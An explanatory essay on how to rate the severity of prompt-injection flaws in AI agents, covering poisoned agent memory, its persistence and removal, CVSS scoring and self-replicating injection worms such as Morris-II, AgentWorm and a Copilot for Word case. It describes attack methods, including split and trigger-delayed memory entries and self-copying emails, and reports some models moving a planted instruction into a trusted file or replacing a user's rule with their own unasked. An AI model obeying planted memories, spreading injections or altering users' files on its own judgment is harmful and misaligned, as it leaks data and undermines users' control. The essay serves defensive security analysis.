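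Products can draw this line at least some of the time. When Gadgil and colleagues tried to get coding agents to overwrite their own memory files using outside content, simple attempts failed, so they planted the rules themselves. Developers who let any web page write to memory have made a choice that others have avoided. Saving more freely may help an agent on long projects, but that benefit doesn't mean the design has no flaw.

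The objection is stronger when users install the hostile rule themselves. People use public repositories to share instruction files for coding agents, and someone who copies a file adopts every line of it. This is more like installing a malicious program than a failure of the agent's memory.

### Whether a harmless memory stays harmless

Why should an entry have any severity if it does no harm when it arrives? The low rates for unrelated requests suggest that many such entries will never matter.

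Gao and colleagues built their tests around the exceptions. In one example, an attacker tells an agent three things on separate occasions: a company has two deployment environments, the new one is faster, and the new one is at a certain address. Each statement is plausible alone, but together they lead the agent to send the company's software to the attacker. Other entries, like the month-end rule, do nothing until a particular task comes up.

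The researchers then added a check that compares each new entry with what the memory already holds. It cut the attack's success rate from 45% to 5% for openly harmful entries, from 52% to 23% for harm split across several entries, and from 77% to 28% for entries that wait for a trigger. So an entry that passes an automatic check when it is added may still be dangerous.

That doesn't justify rating every false memory by the worst thing it might become. FIRST's rule that analysts count only outcomes the attacker can confidently reach is a sensible limit here too. If the product already offers a mailbox connection and a researcher shows that a planted entry can use it, the resulting theft counts. Harm that depends on a tool the vendor might release next year doesn't count yet, though the tool's release would be a reason to rate the flaw again.

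### Whether deletion is easy

Deleting a hostile entry works well once someone has found it. When Gao and colleagues removed the hostile entries from what the agent retrieved, 89% to 96% of the corrupted answers became correct, depending on the type of attack. But they knew which entries to remove, and a user generally won't.

Copies make a persistent injection harder to remove. In *MemoryDojo*, an agent that acted on a hostile entry sometimes recorded what it had done, which put the instruction into memory again. With attacks tuned to each memory system, 37–63% of the retrievals that brought back hostile content included at least one such copy. Deleting only the original entry would have left the copy behind. In one of Gadgil and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 moved an instruction to install a vulnerable package into the most trusted file in the workspace, without installing the package.

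Users also can't count on the assistant to delete instructions it recognises as hostile. Opus 4.7 identified a planted rule about recommending a credit card, refused to follow it and offered to delete it, but the rule was still there at the end of nine sequences out of ten. It is reasonable to ask before deleting a user's files, but doing so leaves the rule in place for the next session, and perhaps for a weaker model. GPT-5.2 and Haiku 4.5 sometimes deleted the rule without asking and replaced it with a safety rule of their own.

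Ordinary memory upkeep doesn't reliably remove planted entries either. *MemPoison* (2026), a different paper from Gao and colleagues' work of the same name, planted entries designed to survive and then ran 10 to 40 rounds of harmless dialogue. The attack stayed effective while the system merged, updated and discarded memories. Merging damaged the genuine memories more than the planted ones, and accuracy on normal tasks fell from 0.93 to 0.81.

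Easy deletion is therefore a reason to lower *s* only if users can find the entry. A page that lists each memory with its source and date would help more than a delete button alone.

### Stored and reflected cross-site scripting

Web security has long had a version of this dispute. In reflected cross-site scripting, the attacker's code usually arrives in a link and runs in the browser of the person who opens it. In stored cross-site scripting, the website saves the code, perhaps in a comment, and the code runs for everyone who views the page. Gadgil and colleagues compare ordinary indirect injection to the reflected type and memory-based injection to the stored type. Xie and colleagues start from the same comparison.

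Authorities on web security disagree about whether stored cross-site scripting is worse than reflected. MITRE, which maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses, holds that the consequence is the same for both and that only the route to the server differs. OWASP's 2017 list, reproduced in Quality Clouds' *Cross-Site Scripting (XSS)*, rates the impact as moderate for reflected attacks and severe for stored ones. Both positions make sense if MITRE is rating the harm to one visitor and OWASP the harm to all visitors together. OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting* calls the stored type extremely dangerous on blogs and forums because so many people see the content.

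CVSS has no metric for whether an attacker's code is stored. Vulners, a vulnerability database, lists a score of 6.1 for a reflected flaw in phpMyAdmin, a tool for managing databases. Suppose a stored flaw had the same effects, but the attacker needed an ordinary account to post the code. Under the 3.1 formula, the account requirement would lower exploitability from 2.835 to 2.268 and the score from 6.1 to 5.4, even though the stored flaw could affect every visitor.

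The stored type can score higher under version 4.0 because the victim has to do less, not because the code persists. Debricked's *The CVSS score gets updated to CVSS v4.0* explains that visiting a page that holds stored code counts as passive interaction, which scores higher than active interaction.

The precedent of stored cross-site scripting only partly supports escalation, because a stored script usually reaches many people, while a poisoned personal memory affects one person repeatedly. OWASP's reason for calling stored attacks severe applies well to a retrieval store that serves a whole department, but only loosely to one employee's assistant.

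Poisoned memory is harder to clean up than stored cross-site scripting, which supports a higher rating. A website can fix stored cross-site scripting by converting special characters when it displays a page, which also stops any code already in its database from running. Language models have no equivalent way to mark old text as harmless, so someone has to find and remove the malicious entries.

### Four hard cases

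In the cases below, an analyst rates the total harm as if it had occurred in one session. All use CVSS 3.1 with a network attack, low complexity, no privileges required, user interaction required and unchanged scope. Each score covers only the main harm, not the change to the memory itself, so that the cases are comparable.

| Case | Score for one occasion | Score for the total | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
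| A false hobby | 4.3 | 4.3 | Repetition adds almost nothing |
| A planted product preference | 4.3 | 4.3, or 6.5 if it steers large or repeated spending | Depends on what the user buys |
| A standing instruction to leak data | 4.3 | 6.5 | Each session exposes something new |
| A single theft of an entire mailbox | 6.5 | 6.5 | The first session exposes nearly everything |

If a prompt injection stores a memory that the user plays golf, the assistant may bring up golf for years. The total harm is still negligible, so the memory's persistence shouldn't change the severity rating.

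The product preference is harder to judge, partly because the evidence conflicts. Xie and colleagues found that planted preferences changed the agent's choice in only 7% of attempts, compared with 74% for false facts and 36% for actions. They suggest that a preference has to override the criteria the agent already uses. But in Gadgil and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 recommended the planted credit card in every first session and 90% of second sessions, while Opus 4.7 never did. The user in those tests had asked an open question about managing everyday spending, which left more room for a suggestion.

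The harm also varies with the purchase. A bias towards one brand of soft drink costs the user little over a year. Most people who take a poor credit card on an assistant's advice will do so only once, so further recommendations add little harm. An assistant that helps a company choose suppliers every week could repeat an expensive mistake many times, which would justify a High integrity impact.

A standing instruction to leak data is the clearest case for escalation. Pulipaka and colleagues give the example of a false memory that the user always wants exported files uploaded to an address the attacker controls. Each later export would then be leaked, including files that didn't exist when the attack arrived. In their tests, such memories were harder to plant than commercial preferences, but that difficulty doesn't limit how much data a successful attack can take.

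The mailbox theft doesn't persist, yet it deserves a higher rating than most attacks that do. Storing the instruction would only let the attacker also steal mail that arrives later. That might matter a great deal to a particular victim, but it wouldn't raise the confidentiality impact, which is already at the maximum rating of High.

A fixed bonus for persistence would wrongly rank the false hobby above the stolen mailbox. Microsoft's bug bar for Windows raises the severity of lasting tampering by at least one level in common scenarios. A one-level increase on these CVSS bands would move the false hobby from Medium to High and leave the stolen mailbox at Medium.

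## Should spread raise severity in its own right?

If a planted memory leaks twenty details about one person, an analyst can rate them together as one larger loss from one system. A self-copying injection that leaks one detail from each of twenty people is harder to rate, because CVSS scores don't account for the number of customers affected.

### What counts as spread

An injection spreads when one assistant acts on it and puts a copy where another assistant reads and acts on it, without further help from the attacker. The wording can change as long as the copy still makes the next assistant pass it on.

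A prompt's ability to copy itself isn't enough to raise severity. PromptRiskDB's *LLM Prompt Self-Replication* reproduces the entry on self-replicating prompts from MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The entry covers any injection designed to make a model repeat the prompt in its output, but such an injection doesn't spread unless another assistant reads that output.

If an attacker emails one document to a million people and every infection comes directly from that email, the injection has wide reach but has not spread. An injection that makes one assistant delete files, post messages and change a calendar has misused many tools but compromised only one assistant. Errors can also cascade between agents without an injection spreading. For example, a purchasing agent might pass a wrong price to an accounting agent, which pays the wrong amount. The accounting agent has received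 bad data but no instruction to pass on, and it will handle the next order correctly.

AI can also drive a conventional worm. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a program that used a language model to work out how to break into each machine on a closed test network. In seven-day runs, it spread to an average of 20 machines and produced up to seven generations of copies. But it exploited ordinary software flaws, and the machines it infected didn't need an AI assistant, so it wasn't a prompt injection.

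### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists measure spread with the reproduction number, R. Here it means the average number of new assistants that each compromised assistant infects. One case leads to R more, those lead to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first case, is

1 + R + R² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R)

This gives 2 cases if R is 0.5 and 10 if R is 0.9. If every case does equal harm, the share of the harm that falls on people other than the first victim is R. A rating that covers only the first victim's system therefore misses 90% of the expected harm when R is 0.9 and 20% when R is 0.2.

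When R is above 1, the sum grows without limit, but a real outbreak is limited by the number of vulnerable assistants. As it grows, more copies reach assistants that already have the injection. New infections start to fall once the share of assistants still susceptible drops below 1 ÷ R, or a quarter if R is 4. People also respond by deleting copies, switching off features and blocking the text.

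A chain can die out by chance even if R is above 1. If the number of new infections from each case follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events, a chain with an R of 1.2 dies out 69% of the time. But if an attacker starts ten separate chains, there is only a 2% chance that all of them die out.

For an injection that travels by email, R is roughly

copies sent × share of recipients with a vulnerable assistant × chance it reads the copy × chance it obeys

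Suppose a compromised assistant sends 20 copies, half the recipients have a vulnerable assistant, half of those assistants read the email, and 40% of those follow its instructions. Then R is 20 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 2, enough for an outbreak. If employees have to approve outgoing mail and catch three-quarters of the copies, R falls to 0.5 and the expected total is two cases.

Each term depends on something a vendor or customer can change. Shared channels increase the number of assistants each copy reaches, and permission to send without approval increases the number of copies. If everyone in a company uses the same model, an injection that works on one assistant will probably work on the next. Automatic reading raises the chance that an assistant sees the copy. In his August 2026 blog post *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, Miessler suggests that attackers may hold back until most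 people have AI reading their email.

Persistence also raises R, because a stored injection has more time to spread. If it infects an average of 0.2 new assistants per session and has a 90% chance of surviving to the next session, R is 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 2. If it weren't stored, the same injection would have an R of 0.2 and would soon die out. A vendor that stops unsafe memory writes may therefore prevent an outbreak even if it does nothing to limit copying.

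### Early experiments with email and agent networks

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, tested a self-propagating injection called Morris-II, named after the Morris worm of 1988. They built their own email assistant to avoid releasing a worm into a real product. The assistant used Gemini 1.5 Flash and searched past emails whenever it wrote a new one. They gave it the mailboxes of 20 employees from the Enron email archive, with 100 genuine emails each, and added the worm to every mailbox.

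The assistant then wrote 3,000 emails. An attempt succeeded if the search retrieved the worm, the model copied it word for word, and the email included private information from other messages. With 20 emails retrieved each time, about 20% of attempts succeeded when the assistant was replying to a message or expanding a draft. The rate was lower when the assistant wrote from a subject line alone, because the search found the worm less often.

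Cohen and colleagues conclude that the worm would reach a new assistant about once in every five emails. At that rate, an employee who sent ten emails to ten people with the same assistant would infect two of them, if their assistants stored the message and later retrieved it. But the search returned 20 emails from a mailbox of about 100. In a mailbox of 10,000, a worm would have to rank above far more emails to be retrieved. The tested worm also opened with a paragraph about Enron, which helped it match Enron employees' emails. In a test that retrieved 70% of the mailbox, the search found this version 77% of the time and a version with a generic greeting only 19.5% of the time.

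Copying was much more reliable than retrieval. In another test, the researchers passed the worm along a simulated line of 20 employees and made sure the assistant retrieved it at every hop. The success rate stayed above 90% until the eleventh hop, then fell to between 40% and 80% by the twentieth, depending on how many emails the model read. It also varied by model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet staying near 100% and Gemini 1.5 Pro falling to 64% by the last hop.

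*Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) says Morris-II spreads without user interaction, which is too strong. In the attack Cohen and colleagues describe, a person asks for a draft and sends the result. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains more carefully that the recipient doesn't have to click anything, but the application must still index, retrieve and process the message automatically.

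Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* (2024) studied groups of agents that message each other, rather than email. Self-replicating injections did better than non-replicating ones in most of their scenarios. According to the summary in *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), the infections spread faster when all agents shared one message history than when each saw only part of it. The survey also describes spread in decentralised networks as following a logistic curve, which rises quickly and then levels off as uninfected agents run out. This fits the theory, but Lee and Tiwari mostly tested simple arrangements of agents, and their results for Claude were preliminary.

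### Tests on newer models and products

The most detailed recent experiment, reported in *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), used OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers and connect to chat services. It consisted of 2,250 trials on an isolated network, with five models, three routes of infection and three harmful tasks. A trial succeeded only if the agent saved the injection in its configuration file, carried out the task after a restart, and then included the injection in a reply to a harmless message.

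Overall, 63% of trials succeeded, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5. The most effective route was a malicious add-on from a public marketplace, which succeeded in 82% of trials. Each trial allowed up to three attempts, each with up to eight turns of conversation. First-attempt success rates ranged from 22% to 62%.

Some agents refused the harmful task but still passed the injection on. Kimi-K2.5 carried out the task in 48% of trials but repeated the injection in its replies in 55%. A vendor that tests only whether its assistant carries out the harmful task would miss these cases.

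Zhang and colleagues also ran 90 chains of up to five hops. The injection travelled an average of 4.8 hops as an add-on, 4.1 as a web page and 3.0 when the agents had to write it out themselves. In the last case, the wording became vaguer with each retelling, and a coordinator's directive could end up as a peer's suggestion.

Their estimates of R are less reliable than these measurements because the contact rate is assumed. They multiply each model's success rate by five, which they call a conservative number of peers for each agent to contact per cycle, and get 4.2 for MiniMax-M2.5 and 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5. If each infected agent contacted only one new peer before someone cleaned it up, R would be 0.84 and 0.40, and the expected totals would be about six cases and fewer than two, respectively.

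The estimates also count infections per cycle, not over the whole time an agent stays infected. Zhang and colleagues initially assume that people clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle, so an infection lasts 20 cycles on average. Over that time, they get reproduction numbers of 21 to 32. Even if people cleaned up half of infected agents every cycle, their model predicts that 37–58% would remain infected. But every agent in the model has the same number of contacts, whereas in real networks the number varies.

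*Mind Viruses* (2026) used an evolutionary search to find messages that would make agents pass on an instruction to take some action, from the mildly annoying to the destructive, and tested candidates over two hops. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports a worm that moved between different agent frameworks through stored files, with no human involvement, which suggests that using a mix of products doesn't reliably prevent spread. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes AgentHopper, a demonstration that used code repositories to spread between coding assistants.

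Data scientist Håkon Måløy went further and demonstrated self-copying in a commercial product. Willison (2026), in *AI Worming through Word*, explains that an attacker hides instructions in a document that someone later uses as a source for a new document in Copilot for Word. Copilot may then alter the new document and copy the hidden instructions into it. According to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*, Måløy's injection changed figures and still worked 144 days after he reported it to Microsoft. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* reports that it had survived a patch and a model upgrade.

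A person still has to use an infected document in Copilot before the injection can spread again. R therefore depends on how often people build new documents from old ones, which makes it hard to estimate. A quarterly report might infect the next one only after three months, while a sales template could infect dozens of documents in a week.

In June 2026, OpenAI used GPT-Red, an automated system that searches for attacks, to find self-replicating injections that worked on its own models. It disclosed them on 25 September. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that the injections copied themselves through emails, files, code comments and Slack messages. The vulnerable models were research versions based on GPT-5.4-mini and, in the Slack case, GPT-5.5. OpenAI's published examples show one agent copying an injection, not a chain of agents infecting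 each other.

In the simplest example, an email told the agent to reply in Spanish and quote the whole message. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) explains that the quoted text could then have the same effect on later replies. Many email programs quote the original message anyway, so an injection may sometimes be copied even if the model ignores the instruction to copy it.

| Demonstration | System | What the researchers showed |
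|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Purpose-built email assistant | 20 simulated hops, with retrieval guaranteed |
| Zhang and colleagues | Unmodified OpenClaw on an isolated network | Chains of up to five hops |
| Måløy | Copilot for Word, a commercial product | Copying from one document into another |
| OpenAI | Simulated email, files and Slack | Copying by a single agent |

### Whether an outbreak has happened

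There appears to be no public record of a self-propagating injection spreading among real users. Måløy's demonstration used a real product, but he withheld the exact text, and nobody has reported attackers using it. When OpenAI published its findings, it had seen no sign of self-replicating injections outside its training and evaluation environments, including in real security incidents.

This is decent evidence against a large outbreak. Cohen and colleagues point out that the worm or the data it leaks is visible in the emails it produces, so someone would probably notice thousands of infected messages. A small outbreak could more easily go unnoticed, especially if the injection used hidden text and made only minor changes. Vendors can also fix hosted assistants without telling anyone.

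### The argument for escalation

The case for a higher rating is that a single attack with a self-copying injection can harm many people, while ordinary scores reflect little or none of the extra harm. The injection can also get past defences that would stop the attacker's own emails, because later copies come from colleagues.

The organisation that lets the injection through may suffer little of this harm. If an employee's assistant leaks one meeting title and infects fifty customers, the employer has little reason to treat its own loss as urgent. The vendor is better placed to warn everyone, since it knows the flaw affects all its customers' assistants.

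A critic could reply that the attacker can just send more emails. This objection is strong when R is low. If R is 0.5, copying doubles the expected number of victims, but so would doubling the length of the mailing list. The objection is weaker when R is above 1, or when the later victims are people the attacker couldn't have reached directly.

### Does R belong to the flaw?

R depends on how many people a user emails and which assistants those people have, so it can't be a fixed property of a vulnerability. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenClaw's sandbox, which restricts what the agent can do, completely stopped their worm, but none of the public configurations they examined had the necessary controls switched on. The same flaw could therefore have an R of zero in one company and well above 1 in another.

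But some of the terms that make up R are properties of the product. A vendor knows whether its assistant reads incoming messages automatically, can send without approval, and checks its output for copied instructions. Cohen and colleagues built such a check, which compares each draft with the emails the model has just read. It caught every worm in their main test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of normal emails. It was less accurate on a different set of emails, and they didn't test it against attackers who knew about it.

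The vendor can therefore establish whether an injection can copy itself under default settings, even if it can't calculate a single R that applies to every customer. FIRST already has analysts assume a reasonable worst case for other properties, and they could judge whether an injection can spread without human action in the same way. That approach wouldn't support a specific figure such as an R of 4.2.

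### Do existing scores already count the harm?

CVSS 4.0 already counts serious harm to subsequent systems, so adding points for spread could count that harm twice. But the score doesn't rise when small harms affect many people. For persistence, an analyst can rate the total harm as if it happened at once, but that doesn't help here because CVSS doesn't add up losses across customers.

### Will the demonstrations transfer?

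Newer models may resist injections that worked on older ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had six times fewer failures on its hardest benchmark of direct prompt injections, and the company is now training future models against self-replication. A sixfold drop in the success rate at each hop would lower an R of 4.2 to 0.7, and an outbreak would end after about three cases. But self-propagating injections arrive indirectly, so the improvement on direct injections may not apply to them.

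Måløy's injection survived a model upgrade, which is a reason not to assume that training will solve the problem. Still, a vendor should test its current product before describing a flaw as wormable, because Morris-II's success on models from 2024 is not enough to show that a worm would spread through that product.

### How "wormable" worked for older flaws

Security teams have dealt with worms for decades without a spread metric in CVSS. Three Windows flaws, which all let an attacker run code over a network without any action by the victim, show how warnings about spread worked alongside the score.

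| Flaw | CVSS 3 base score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| EternalBlue, CVE-2017-0144 | 8.1 (High) | The WannaCry and NotPetya worms |
| BlueKeep, CVE-2019-0708 | 9.8 (Critical) | Some attacks, but no major worm |
| SMBGhost, CVE-2020-0796 | 10.0 (Critical) | Some attacks, but no major worm |

Strictly, EternalBlue is the name of an exploit for the 2017 flaw, and 8.1 is the score NVD listed for years. The flaw did by far the most damage of the three but had the lowest score because NVD rated its attack complexity High. BlueKeep and SMBGhost had the same metric values except for Scope, which was Unchanged for BlueKeep and Changed for SMBGhost. That difference raised the score from 9.8 to the maximum of 10. Neither attack complexity nor Scope measures how well a worm would spread.

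An extra point for wormability would have moved EternalBlue from High to Critical, which is a fair argument for changing the score. But Microsoft already rated the flaw Critical on its own scale. The bigger problem was that many organisations hadn't installed the patch, which had been available for months before either worm struck, as a reader noted in the comments on Schneier's (2026) blog post about AI worms.

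Microsoft called BlueKeep wormable, compared it to the flaw behind WannaCry, and released patches even for Windows XP, which it no longer supported. Security companies also called SMBGhost wormable, and Microsoft patched it two days after its regular monthly update instead of waiting for the next one. Neither flaw led to a major worm. That doesn't show the warnings were wrong, since they may have persuaded people to patch in time, but it does show that "wormable" means a worm is possible and shouldn't be read as a forecast.

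Training a model to resist a prompt injection usually only lowers the injection's chance of working, whereas installing the Windows patch closed the route on that computer. A vendor may therefore get R below 1 without being able to say that the flaw is gone.

### Raising the score, adding a flag or changing the priority

Raising every self-copying injection by one severity band would cause the same problem as a fixed bonus for persistence. The self-copying variant would move from Medium to High and outrank the theft of an entire mailbox, even if R were 0.2 and the injection leaked an average of only 1.25 meeting titles. It might deserve the higher rating if R were 2, but the base score would be the same in both cases.

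A separate flag avoids this problem because it doesn't change the score. It would need to be more specific than the existing Automatable label, which CISA applied to EchoLeak but not to the possibly wormable GitHub Copilot flaw. A useful flag would record whether a second assistant acted on the copy, how many hops the researchers demonstrated, and what a person had to do at each one. OpenAI's examples would be marked "copying shown, spread not shown", while the OpenClaw attack would get a stronger warning. But people often sort flaws by score and may never look at the flag.

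Changing only the repair priority would deal with the most urgent consequence of spread, which is that cases multiply while the repair is delayed. If R is 2 and each generation takes a day, one case becomes about 2,000 in ten days. If each generation takes a month, the vendor has much more time. Priority can reflect this difference in speed, which neither a severity score nor R measures. SSVC can already take automation and public harm into account.

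But customers learn nothing from a vendor's internal priority. With a hosted assistant, the vendor repairs the model, but customers decide whether it may send email without approval. If they know the injection spreads, they can withdraw that permission the same day. They can learn this from the flag, which both sides can use to set their own priorities. A higher score makes sense when the copies seriously harm another system, and CVSS 4.0 already allows for that.
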